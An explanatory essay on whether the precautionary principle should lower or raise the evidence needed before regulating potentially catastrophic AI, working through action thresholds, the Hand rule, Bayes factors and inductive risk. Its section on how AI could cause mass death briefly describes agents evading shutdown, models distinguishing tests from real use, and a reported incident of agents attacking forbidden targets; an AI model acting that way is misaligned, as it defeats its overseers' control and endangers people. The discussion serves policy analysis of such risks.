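# Severity and the Standard of Proof: The Precautionary Principle and Catastrophic AI Risk

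## What the dispute is about

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective measures against a serious threat before scientists have established that the threat is real. Its best-known wording, which governments adopted in 1992, covers damage to the environment. Policy writers now disagree about whether the same reasoning should apply to artificial intelligence (AI), which some of its developers believe could kill everyone. Much of the argument is about how the severity of an alleged harm should affect the strength of evidence required before a government acts. Some people think a graver harm calls for less evidence, while others think it calls for more.

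Suppose a company has built a new AI system and wants to release it. The agency that must decide whether to allow this consults forty specialists, and nine of them warn that the system could cause deaths on the scale of a world war. The nine are competent and have done serious work. The other thirty-one think the danger is remote or too vague to assess. When the agency presses the nine for a probability, their answers range from 1 to 50 percent, and none can derive the figure from data or a tested theory.

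The agency's head of licensing wants to withhold the licence. She says that if the nine are right, nobody will get a second chance, whereas a year's delay would lose the company some money and keep some useful software from the public. The agency's chief counsel wants to grant the licence unless the nine can offer stronger evidence. He thinks a claim that software will kill millions is extraordinary, and that if nine hunches are enough to close a lawful business, any alarm would be enough if the predicted harm were large. He wants an explanation of how the deaths would happen and some test that bears on it. She treats the size of the harm as a reason to act now, while he treats it as a reason to ask for more evidence.

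*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, by the law professor Tokson (2024), opens with a similar scene, but in it most researchers in the field share the fear. The decision is harder when only a minority gives the warning, because neither official can simply defer to the profession.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that he had resigned and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Lawmakers of both parties called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). In a post that week, Congressman Khanna (2026) demanded a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, certification before release, and criminal penalties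 for releasing a model without it. He made a small error in the only evidence the post gave, attributing Hubinger's 10 percent figure to Coxon and omitting the ten-year period.

President Trump said that he had no such concerns. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attributed the warnings to fear of data centres and of change. Both men dismissed the alarm rather than asking for better evidence, so their position differs from the counsel's.

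The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) set out the counsel's position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that a government which takes costly measures because of a probability owes the public an explanation of that probability, and that forecasters of human extinction cannot give one. They still wanted governments to act, but through measures that would do good even if the danger turned out to be negligible.

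Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this predicament the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. AI systems also change faster than researchers can study their effects, so the evidence may never be complete.

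### How AI could cause deaths on that scale

Researchers worry about two main routes to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control. Modern AI systems learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and other data. Developers do not write their behaviour line by line, and still understand their inner workings poorly. One system can do many kinds of work, such as writing software or explaining laboratory methods. Misuse means using those abilities to cause harm. For example, a group with little training might get help in making a biological weapon, or attackers might find and exploit flaws in the software that a country's hospitals depend on. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Companies now build "agents", AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and a capable enough agent might pursue something its makers never intended and evade their attempts to stop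 it. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. From evidence up to the end of 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that their instructions had ruled out. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, treats the incident as a possible sign of worse to come.

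The nine specialists might fear that people will misuse AI or that AI will slip out of human control. The difference matters because each risk requires different tests. An agency can measure how much an AI system helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. To learn whether a system would slip out of control, the agency has to watch what it does when it could disobey, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

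"Mass death" also covers both catastrophic harm, which kills people or destroys value on a very large scale, and existential harm, which ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An engineered plague that killed one person in ten, or some 800 million people, would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as existential even if it began without any deaths. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds the phrase in his title grimly funny and asks what could be as bad as extinction. One answer is permanent ruin of this kind.

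Whether a catastrophe would cause extinction affects both the arithmetic and the evidence. Anyone who counts the loss of all future generations gets a figure for extinction so large that a minute probability seems to justify almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor liken this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. A catastrophe that people survive has a finite toll, though the sums are still alarming, since a 1 percent chance of a billion deaths comes to 10 million deaths on average. Historical records of plagues and wars can inform estimates of survivable catastrophes, but there is no record of human extinctions.

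### Severity, probability, evidence and proof

A more ordinary example helps distinguish the main concepts. A company wants to build a chemical plant upstream of a town of 40,000 people who drink from the river.

*Severity* is how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. If a leak at the plant would make 400 people ill, its severity is the same whether leaks are common or rare.

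*Probability* is how likely the harm is. The engineers expect one leak in a thousand years of operation. A better valve might reduce that to one in ten thousand years, but a leak would still make 400 people ill.

People often use the word "risk" to cover both probability and severity. Benthall defines it as the probability of a hazard times the value exposed to it times the vulnerability of what is exposed. For the plant, the yearly chance of a leak is 0.001, the exposed population is 40,000, and one in a hundred of them would fall ill, so the risk is 0.001 × 40,000 × 0.01, or 0.4 illnesses a year. The severity is the product of the last two factors, 400 illnesses. Benthall objects that in talk of extinction, the exposure is vast and easy to state, but the hazard is just "AI", a term too vague to be assigned a probability.

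*Strength of evidence* is how well the available information supports a claim. Two people can give the same probability on very different evidence. Suppose two engineers each estimate a one in a thousand chance that a valve will leak in a given year. One has records from plants with the same valve, which show five leaks in a combined 5,000 years of operation. The other is making her best guess about a valve that nobody has ever run. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with aliens. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people wouldn't be impressed by the number and would ask what it was based on.

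The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before someone acts on a claim. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually needs only to find the claim more likely true than not. Suppose two towns receive the same permit application for a plant, with the same guess that the chance of a leak is one in a thousand a year. The first town refuses a permit only if a leak is more likely than not during the plant's fifty-year life. The chance over fifty years is about 5 percent, so it grants the permit. The second town refuses whenever a competent engineer can give a plausible account of how a leak would happen. An engineer can, so it refuses the permit.

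*Burden of proof* determines which party loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. Suppose a company needs a permit, and engineers cannot agree on whether its valve is sound. The town will refuse the permit if the company has to show safety, but will have to grant it if the town's own inspectors have to show danger. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, uses a plant near fragile land to illustrate shifting the burden to the company, which it calls the most controversial part of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the company then has to prove safety up to some threshold, not with absolute certainty as critics sometimes assume, and that how high the threshold should be is a separate question. A town could put the burden on the company and still accept one clean inspection as enough.

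The agency's head of licensing and its counsel agree about the severity of the harm, and may well agree that the evidence is weak. They disagree about the standard of proof, and about who should bear the loss while the evidence stays as it is. Similarly, Ethics Unwrapped finds that AI plainly meets the precautionary principle's condition of serious threatened damage, but doubts that current knowledge meets its condition on evidence. The open questions are how demanding the evidence condition should be and whether the size of the harm should change it.

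### Two meanings of "caution"

Both officials could call themselves cautious. The head of licensing is cautious about a technology and would hold it back until people know more about it. The counsel is cautious about an alarm and about using state power in response. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues for the second kind of caution. He warns against rushed regulation and thinks that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with whatever threats AI brings. His position can be called prudent or reckless, depending on which legitimate sense of "caution" is meant, so praising caution doesn't help resolve the dispute unless the speaker says what the caution is about.

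People who are slow to believe an alarm are usually also reluctant to use state power, but someone can have one kind of restraint without the other. Toxicologists often set a limit for humans by dividing the dose that animals tolerate by 100. They use this as a protective assumption until they have better information, without believing that humans are a hundred times as sensitive. A regulator can therefore act quickly against a danger while being slow to believe in it. Conversely, a person may find the warnings about AI quite convincing and still not want to give any government the power to license software.

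Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to restraint in both senses. They doubt the forecasts, and they hold as a principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle, taken seriously, would rule out a great many existing laws. He has a point, since reasonable people dispute the basis of much ordinary regulation. But his reply does not defeat a milder form of the principle. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that explanation matters more as a policy becomes more burdensome, and still more when the burdens fall unevenly. One can accept that without rejecting laws such as building codes.

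### The lower-proof and higher-proof views

The head of licensing holds the *lower-proof view* that greater severity justifies acting against a threat on weaker evidence. The counsel holds the *higher-proof view* that a graver alleged harm requires stronger evidence, either because of its gravity or because of the heavier measures it would justify.

The two views differ on the standard of proof for restricting AI, not on how dangerous AI is. Whichever standard applies, people convinced that disaster is close will want restrictions, and people who think the fear is baseless will oppose them. The choice of standard matters to people who find the evidence too weak to settle the question but too serious to ignore.

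Each view rests on several independent arguments. Those who favour a lower standard of proof argue that missing a real catastrophe does far more harm than taking a needless precaution. They also argue that a government should guard against the worst outcome when nobody can supply probabilities, and that some losses leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Those who favour a higher standard argue that very large harms may be rarer than small ones, so a claim of a very large harm is less likely to be true at the outset. They also argue that drastic measures do damage of their own, and that those who bear it deserve good reasons. Refuting one of these arguments leaves the others intact. Someone could also accept the argument about drastic measures but reject the one about the rarity of very large harms. That person would ask for little evidence before making a company run safety tests and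 a great deal before banning its product, however terrible the harm in question.

A person can be careful about new technology without relying on the precautionary principle. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, the essayist Tomasik thinks that a heavily lopsided burden of proof leads to extreme conclusions whichever side carries it. He prefers to weigh all harms and benefits by their probability, and finds that this also justifies a high degree of caution about novel and transformative technologies.

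The two camps often have different standards of evidence and different measures in mind. The Norwegian commentator Teige wrote in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* in December 2026 that waiting for certainty about the date and form of a catastrophe would set "an impossible standard of proof". Tokson likewise objects to waiting until someone has quantified the danger precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for less than certainty, namely a forecast whose basis the forecaster can explain to a sceptic. The measures they have in mind are restrictions on open releases of AI models, or a halt to development, while Tokson's example of a good first step is a Californian bill of 2024 that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The exchange would be somewhat less heated if each side named the measure and the level of evidence it meant, but they would still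 disagree. Tokson thinks that when most experts in a field warn of catastrophe, their best guesses are already a reason to regulate, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that a guess about extinction, however eminent the guesser, should not influence public policy until someone can show what it is based on.

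## What the precautionary principle says

The best-known wordings of the precautionary principle require different things, so quoting it would not settle the argument between the agency's head of licensing and its counsel. The most often quoted is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). A group of 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists produced a stricter one at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. It appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). European Union officials have a much longer text to work from, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000).

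In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that all wordings of the precautionary principle share three parts. The *harm condition* is the kind of damage that triggers the rule. The *knowledge condition* is how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage. The *remedy* is what someone should then do, from paying for research to stopping the activity. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on Manson's analysis.

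| Wording | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio, 1992 | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | Less than "full scientific certainty" | "Cost-effective measures" |
| Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment | Some causes and effects not yet fully established | "Precautionary measures", of no stated kind |
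| European Commission, 2000 | Possible danger to the environment or to human, animal or plant health | A scientific evaluation that leaves the risk uncertain | Anything from public information to a total ban, or nothing |

The knowledge condition amounts to a standard of proof. None of the three wordings adjusts that standard for how severe the harm is or how burdensome the remedy is, so people on either side of the dispute have to add the adjustment themselves.

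### Who must act, and who must prove

Under Principle 15, states "shall" apply the precautionary approach widely, but the approach only bars them from citing uncertainty as a reason for delay. It does not require them to act on any particular threat. Turner and Hartzell observe that someone who takes no precautions still complies if they justify this on other grounds, such as cost. Principle 15 also leaves the burden of proof wherever national law has put it. The counsel can therefore accept the principle without changing his mind, since he never asked the nine specialists for full certainty.

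The Wingspread Statement goes further and imposes a duty. When an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken", and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The company therefore loses its case for as long as the forty specialists disagree. Turner and Hartzell complain that the passive verb leaves unclear who must take the measures and who must pay for them. The statement also does not specify how strong the company's proof of safety has to be.

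The European Commission allows officials to invoke the principle once someone has identified a possible harm and scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can without settling the risk. Officials may then ban a product, fund research, warn the public or decide to do nothing, which "may be a response in its own right". The Commission treats this choice as political. It also tells officials to take account of a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable, so it would not let the agency dismiss the nine specialists for being outnumbered.

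The Commission decides case by case who bears the burden of proof. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives already have to show that their products are safe before they can sell them. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to show danger, and the Commission rejects any general reversal of that burden. Wingspread is the exception in calling for one. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, most experts agree that the principle does not call for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof. MacLeod adds in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* that shifting the burden is a different kind of act from restriction, though some lawyers see it as an extreme form of it. A ban stops an activity directly, while a shifted burden may lead either to a ban or to a product being sold with extensive safety documentation.

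### Three jobs for one principle

People also use the principle for different purposes, which Steel distinguishes and then tries to combine in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. One purpose is to constrain how officials make decisions without specifying what they should decide. Steel finds this in the idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction. The idea does not specify whether a government should allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water, but it counts against any method that stalls when the science is uncertain, such as a cost-benefit analysis that cannot start without numerical probabilities.

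The principle can also serve as a rule for choosing policies, such as the arsenic limit. One candidate is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Or it can be a rule about evidence, which sets how much a company must show before a new technology counts as safe. Some versions of the evidence rule give alarming findings more weight than reassuring ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that doing this for long will distort a person's beliefs about the world. Defenders answer that a regulator's aim is to prevent harm, and that researchers who want the truth can keep their usual standards.

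These jobs have different consequences for the AI agency. If the nine specialists can never derive a probability, the constraint on method requires the agency to stop waiting for one, but that is not yet a reason to refuse the licence. A demanding rule about evidence might leave the system officially unproven, and the agency would still have to decide whether to allow unproven systems on the market.

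### The dilemma objection

Critics argue that the principle is trivial if one states it weakly and self-defeating if one states it strongly. Steel calls this the dilemma objection. To test it, suppose that the agency proposes a licensing rule. No company may release an advanced AI system until it has shown that the system will not cause mass death, and the review takes a year. Medical researchers use the same systems to look for drugs, so new treatments also arrive a year late, and 20,000 patients die who would otherwise have lived. (The figure is hypothetical.)

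Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, does not object to the weak versions. People buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. The Rio wording would stop opponents of the licensing rule from objecting that the danger isn't fully proved, but they could still point to the 20,000 patients. The weak version does have some content, because it rules out ignoring a danger merely because it is unproven. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. But the weak version doesn't help in choosing between two groups of possible victims, which the licensing rule requires.

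Strong versions do give verdicts, but the verdicts can contradict each other. Manson attacked a version he called the "catastrophe principle". Its harm condition is a catastrophe, and its knowledge condition is met whenever nothing anyone knows rules that catastrophe out. Manson objected that any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. He modeled this on a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, that God might punish people who believe only as a precaution against hell. The licensing rule, for example, might delay an AI system that would have designed the vaccine against a plague that will kill a billion people, so the catastrophe principle both requires and forbids the rule.

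Sunstein reads the strong principle as requiring regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost, provided the risk meets a minimal standard of scientific plausibility. One of his cases is the limit on arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering it from 50 to 10 parts per billion might save as few as six lives a year or more than a hundred, and would cost over $200 million a year. Spending that much may also cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. He doesn't vouch for any of these estimates, but his argument requires only that deaths be plausible under either limit. If any plausible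 risk of death triggers the principle, it forbids both the stricter limit and the looser one.

The AI licensing rule fits this pattern. Sunstein's most familiar example is the "drug lag", in which strict testing protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from reaching them. He suspects that the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on one danger and forget the rest. Someone who pictures a rogue AI and someone who pictures a child waiting for a drug will both find its advice clear, but they will draw opposite conclusions from it.

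The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the version of the principle that Sunstein attacks a straw man, because under most wordings only a severe danger triggers the principle, and the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This is a little unfair to Sunstein, since the Wingspread statement covers any threat of harm. But 20,000 deaths and millions of deaths are plainly unequal harms, and a workable principle has to take that difference into account.

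### Ways out of the dilemma

One common repair is a minimum threshold of evidence, below which officials ignore a threat. This rules out the imagined plague vaccine, but Steel points out that whenever the harm from a precaution also meets the threshold, the principle again recommends both for and against it. In the licensing case, the 20,000 deaths may meet a threshold that the AI catastrophe does not, because late medicines are a familiar harm and the evidence for a catastrophe is less direct. If the threshold is low enough to include both harms, the principle contradicts itself, and if it is high enough to exclude the catastrophe, only the patients count and the principle recommends against the licensing rule. Turner and Hartzell add that a high threshold makes the principle useless in cases of scientific uncertainty, which people introduced it to handle.

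Other defenders try to exclude the patients from the calculation. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests that a precaution is always against a particular danger. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is guarding against infection, and the danger of breeding resistant bacteria is a separate question. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm from one's own action, and he is surely right. Another defence relies on the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a government acts when it imposes a licensing rule, so that belief, if it favours anyone, favours the patients.

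Proportionality is more promising. The European Commission wants measures to fit the level of protection that a society has chosen, and tells officials to compare the overall costs of acting and of not acting. It also gives public health more weight than economic considerations. That would help the head of licensing if her rule cost only money, but health is at stake whether or not she imposes it. Steel thinks that proportionality is the key to resolving the dilemma but that its usual statements are too vague, so he defines it by two tests. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that officials should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. To find the right version for a given case, officials choose a safety target and define the harm condition as missing it.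 They then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that keeps the version consistent.

Suppose the agency's target is to avoid any disaster that kills 10 million people. For its knowledge condition, it uses a "scientifically plausible mechanism", a phrase from a version of the principle quoted in Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*. One of the nine specialists describes such a mechanism, say an AI system that guides a small group through making a virus, and this triggers the licensing rule. The rule's own death toll of 20,000 is far below 10 million, so the same version does not recommend against it. For efficiency, the agency should then choose a less burdensome form of the rule if a three-month review would meet the target as well as a year-long one, or if it could safely exempt systems that only drug laboratories use.

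Suppose the head of licensing asks for a worldwide ban lasting thirty years. A critic might describe a plausible mechanism by which the ban kills 10 million people, through the loss of treatments that would have built on one another. The version of the principle that recommended the ban would then also recommend against it. To rescue the ban, she would need better evidence, enough for the danger from AI to meet a stricter knowledge condition that the danger from lost treatments does not. On Steel's account, then, a heavier remedy tends to require stronger proof, while a graver harm tends to require less, because the side effects of a precaution are less likely to be grave enough to cause a contradiction. This partly supports the head of licensing, and it partly supports the counsel if his worry is about heavy measures rather than large claims.

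The weak point is the choice of target, because neither test determines where the agency should draw the line. If the agency draws it at 10 million deaths, a licensing rule that caused nine million deaths would still pass the consistency test, while at 10,000 even the original one-year review would fail. Steel distinguishes what the principle recommends in a situation from whether one should follow it there, so he could say that nobody should follow it when doing so would cause nine million deaths. But the agency would then need some other way to weigh those deaths against the catastrophe.

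Hartzell-Nichols, who had criticised the Wingspread wording with Turner under the name Hartzell, later gave up on a single principle and proposed several, each for a narrow class of threats. Her catastrophic harm principle has eight conditions, which cover what counts as a catastrophe, what people must know about it and what makes a precaution appropriate. The AI danger might fall under it, while an ordinary delay to medicine would not. This avoids one source of contradiction, but the delay still affects patients, and if a different principle protects them, the agency needs some way to rank the two. Steel asks what makes all of these principles precautionary. He argues that any substantial answer would bring back a unified principle, while the lack of one would leave an empty label. An agency could work with an empty label, but it needs the ranking to decide whether to issue the licence.

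*There is no core to precaution* proposes, more radically, that no single rule or formula can capture precaution. Its model is navigation, where people need different precautions at different stages, from first meeting a problem to resolving it, and ranking them as weaker or stronger makes little sense. On this view, the agency might test a system in isolation, then release it to a few hospitals, then license it generally. Each step could be wise or foolish, but there would be no answer to whether "the" precautionary principle supports the licensing rule.

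MacLeod had argued the opposite, after comparing nine formulations and finding that all of them call for some action to prevent possible harm under uncertainty. But he gives direct restrictions, shifts in the burden of proof and changes in scientific method separate scales, so he doesn't believe in a single scale of strength either. The common element he finds is also very thin, since it covers both the licensing rule and rushing the same AI systems to vaccine laboratories in case a new plague arrives.

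## How much evidence is enough: weighing two mistakes

The head of licensing can make her best argument without citing the precautionary principle. The agency could mistakenly hold back a harmless system or license a deadly one. If the second mistake would be vastly worse than the first, the agency should be willing to make the first many times to avoid making the second once. So she needs to show only that the nine specialists are likely enough to be right to justify the precaution. The probability she needs to show may be below 50%, and the larger the harm, the lower it is.

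According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that regulators of toxic chemicals should weigh the harm from false negatives (harmful substances that pass as safe) against the harm from false positives (harmless substances treated as dangerous). Regulators would need to estimate how much harm each error would do and how likely it is, and Page knew that the probabilities are hard to get. Where the possible harm from a substance is many times its benefit, he thought that "at least a reasonable doubt" about its safety, the same doubt that acquits a defendant in a criminal trial, could be enough to treat it as hazardous and restrict it.

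### The action threshold

Weather forecasters use a simple model of this choice, set out in Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*. Suppose a council must decide each winter evening whether to grit the roads. Gritting costs C and, in the model, prevents all damage from ice. If the council doesn't grit and ice forms, it loses L.

| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Grit the roads | C | C |
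| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If the chance of ice is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while gritting always costs C. The council should therefore grit when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, the *action threshold*. Richardson cites studies that put this threshold at 0.125 for gritting roads, 0.03 for drying raisins and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard owners. An orchard owner who protects his trees whenever the chance of damage is 5 percent will spend the money unnecessarily nineteen times in twenty, but this may still be a good policy.

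The licensing rule from the previous section is assumed to cause 20,000 deaths by delaying medicines. For a disaster that would kill 10 million people, the rule's action threshold is therefore 20,000/10,000,000, or 0.2 percent. The lowest estimate among the nine specialists was 1 percent, five times that threshold. For a disaster that would kill a billion people, the threshold drops to one in 50,000.

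Richardson's council faces the same choice every winter, so it can reasonably care only about its average expense. Nobody can average losses over a long run of global catastrophes. That difference doesn't obviously help the counsel, because people who dislike gambling with large losses will pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk. That is why they buy fire insurance, and it puts their threshold below C/L. The counsel could refuse to use averages for a choice that comes only once, but he would then need another rule.

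### Precautions that only partly work

A year-long review might miss the dangerous system, or a company in another country might release a similar one. If a measure removes only a fraction e of the danger, it saves epL on average, and the threshold rises to C/(eL). If the review would stop one such disaster in ten, the threshold for the disaster that kills 10 million rises from 0.2 percent to 2 percent, and the specialist's estimate of 1 percent no longer gives the agency enough reason to act. If the review would stop fewer than one in 500, it would not be worth 20,000 lives even if the disaster were certain. The head of licensing therefore needs evidence that her rule works as well as evidence of the danger, even when L is large.

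American negligence law has a famous version of the same comparison. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller pierced its hull. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak in time to call for help, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than PL, which means that P is above B/L. Hand put no figures into his formula. He wrote that a storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that someone should have been aboard during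 working hours and that the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

A court uses Hand's formula after an accident to decide who pays, but the agency has to use it before any accident, without the long experience of drifting barges that the judges could draw on.

Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, show how the answer can depend on what other people have already done. In their example, a $1,000 accident has a 10 percent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $100. The injurer could prevent it for $60, while the victim could halve the chance for $40. If neither does anything, both are negligent, because the injurer's $60 would have saved $100 and the victim's $40 would have saved $50. If the victim has already spent her $40, the injurer's $60 would save only the remaining $50, and he may do nothing. Likewise,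 the more testing AI companies already do, the less a licence adds and the higher the threshold for requiring one. But it would be cheapest for the injurer alone to spend $60, since the victim's precaution and the remaining risk together cost $90. An agency that takes the companies' own checks as given might similarly reject a better system that could replace them.

### Bayes factors

The action threshold is the probability that would justify a precaution. How much evidence it takes to reach that threshold depends on the *prior*, the probability of the claim before the new evidence. The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

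At the chemical plant, an inspector scans a valve with a device that flags 90 percent of cracked valves and 3 percent of sound ones. A cracked valve is thirty times as likely to be flagged as a sound one, so a flag has a Bayes factor of 30. If one valve in a thousand is cracked, the odds of a crack before the scan are 1 to 999. Multiplying by the Bayes factor gives odds of 30 to 999 after a flag, or a probability of about 3 percent. The valve is still very likely sound, but the town should insist on a replacement if it costs less than about 3 percent of the damage a cracked valve would do.

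The evidence is strong enough when it lifts the odds to those that match the action threshold. A threshold of C/L corresponds to odds of C to L − C. So:

Bayes factor needed = threshold odds ÷ prior odds = [C/(L − C)] ÷ [prior/(1 − prior)]

Now suppose that the precaution costs 1 unit, that it works perfectly, and that the prior probability of the harm is 1 in 100,000.

| Loss (L) | Action threshold | Threshold odds | Bayes factor needed |
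|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 to 9 | about 11,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 to 99 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | about 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | about 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 to 99,999 | 1 |

These figures illustrate the lower-proof view. When the loss rises from 10 to 1,000, evidence about a hundred times weaker justifies the same precaution. At a loss of 100,000 the required Bayes factor is 1, so the agency needs no evidence beyond the prior. At a loss of a million, it should take the precaution unless someone produces evidence of safety stronger than ten to one. The burden of proof has then moved to the company without anyone deciding that it should. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager fits this last case.

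The strength of a warning from nine specialists out of forty depends on how often specialists warn about deadly systems and how often they warn about harmless ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that a specialist would warn about 30 percent of deadly systems and 15 percent of harmless ones. Each warning then has a Bayes factor of 2, and nine independent warnings multiply to 512, more than enough for a loss of 1,000. But each of the other thirty-one specialists' silence is evidence too, because it is only 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82, times as likely if the system is deadly as if it is harmless. Together, the forty responses have a Bayes factor of only 1.2. If specialists hardly ever warned about harmless systems, nine warnings would be strong evidence. If all nine specialists had based their fears on the same essay, their warnings would be worth little more than one. Nobody can measure the real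 rates, because there is no record of past cases to count.

Reassuring tests need the same scrutiny. Page's *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act* treats two problems as typical of toxic chemicals: "zero-infinity" dilemmas (a tiny chance of an enormous harm) and tests too weak to detect the harm reliably. Suppose a test would catch a dangerous AI system only 20 percent of the time and would wrongly flag a safe one 5 percent of the time. A clean result would have a Bayes factor of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so it would lower the odds that the system is dangerous by only about 16 percent.

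### Should scientists set the threshold?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that choices of this kind arise within science itself. Rudner's premise is that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. Scientists therefore make value judgments as scientists. Philosophers call this the *argument from inductive risk*, where inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

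Rudner argued that people would want much more confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic bomb test, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and whether they had even considered the question in that form.

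In both of Rudner's dangerous cases, the hypothesis that needs strong support is that something is safe. Requiring strong evidence of safety means acting on weaker evidence of danger, so his argument supports the head of licensing. But the counsel can use the same principle. If the hypothesis is "this company's product will kill millions", and accepting it closes the company, the seriousness of a mistake is a reason to ask for more proof.

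*Inductive Risk* traces the idea from Rudner to Heather Douglas, who wrote in 2009 that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". (She means what is here called the standard of proof.)

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so whether a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Using the strictest standard for both doesn't help, because it is stricter than the vet needs. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet apply their own thresholds.

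Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the scientist must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious to his own view. He also admitted that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

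A more practical answer to Jeffrey is that risk estimates often have caution built in. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency's cancer assessors produced an upper bound on a chemical's risk. They took data from the most sensitive sex, strain and species of test animal, often counted benign tumours, and assumed that risk falls in a straight line as the dose shrinks. The science did not require all of those choices. An official who receives only the final figure may not realise that it is already cautious.

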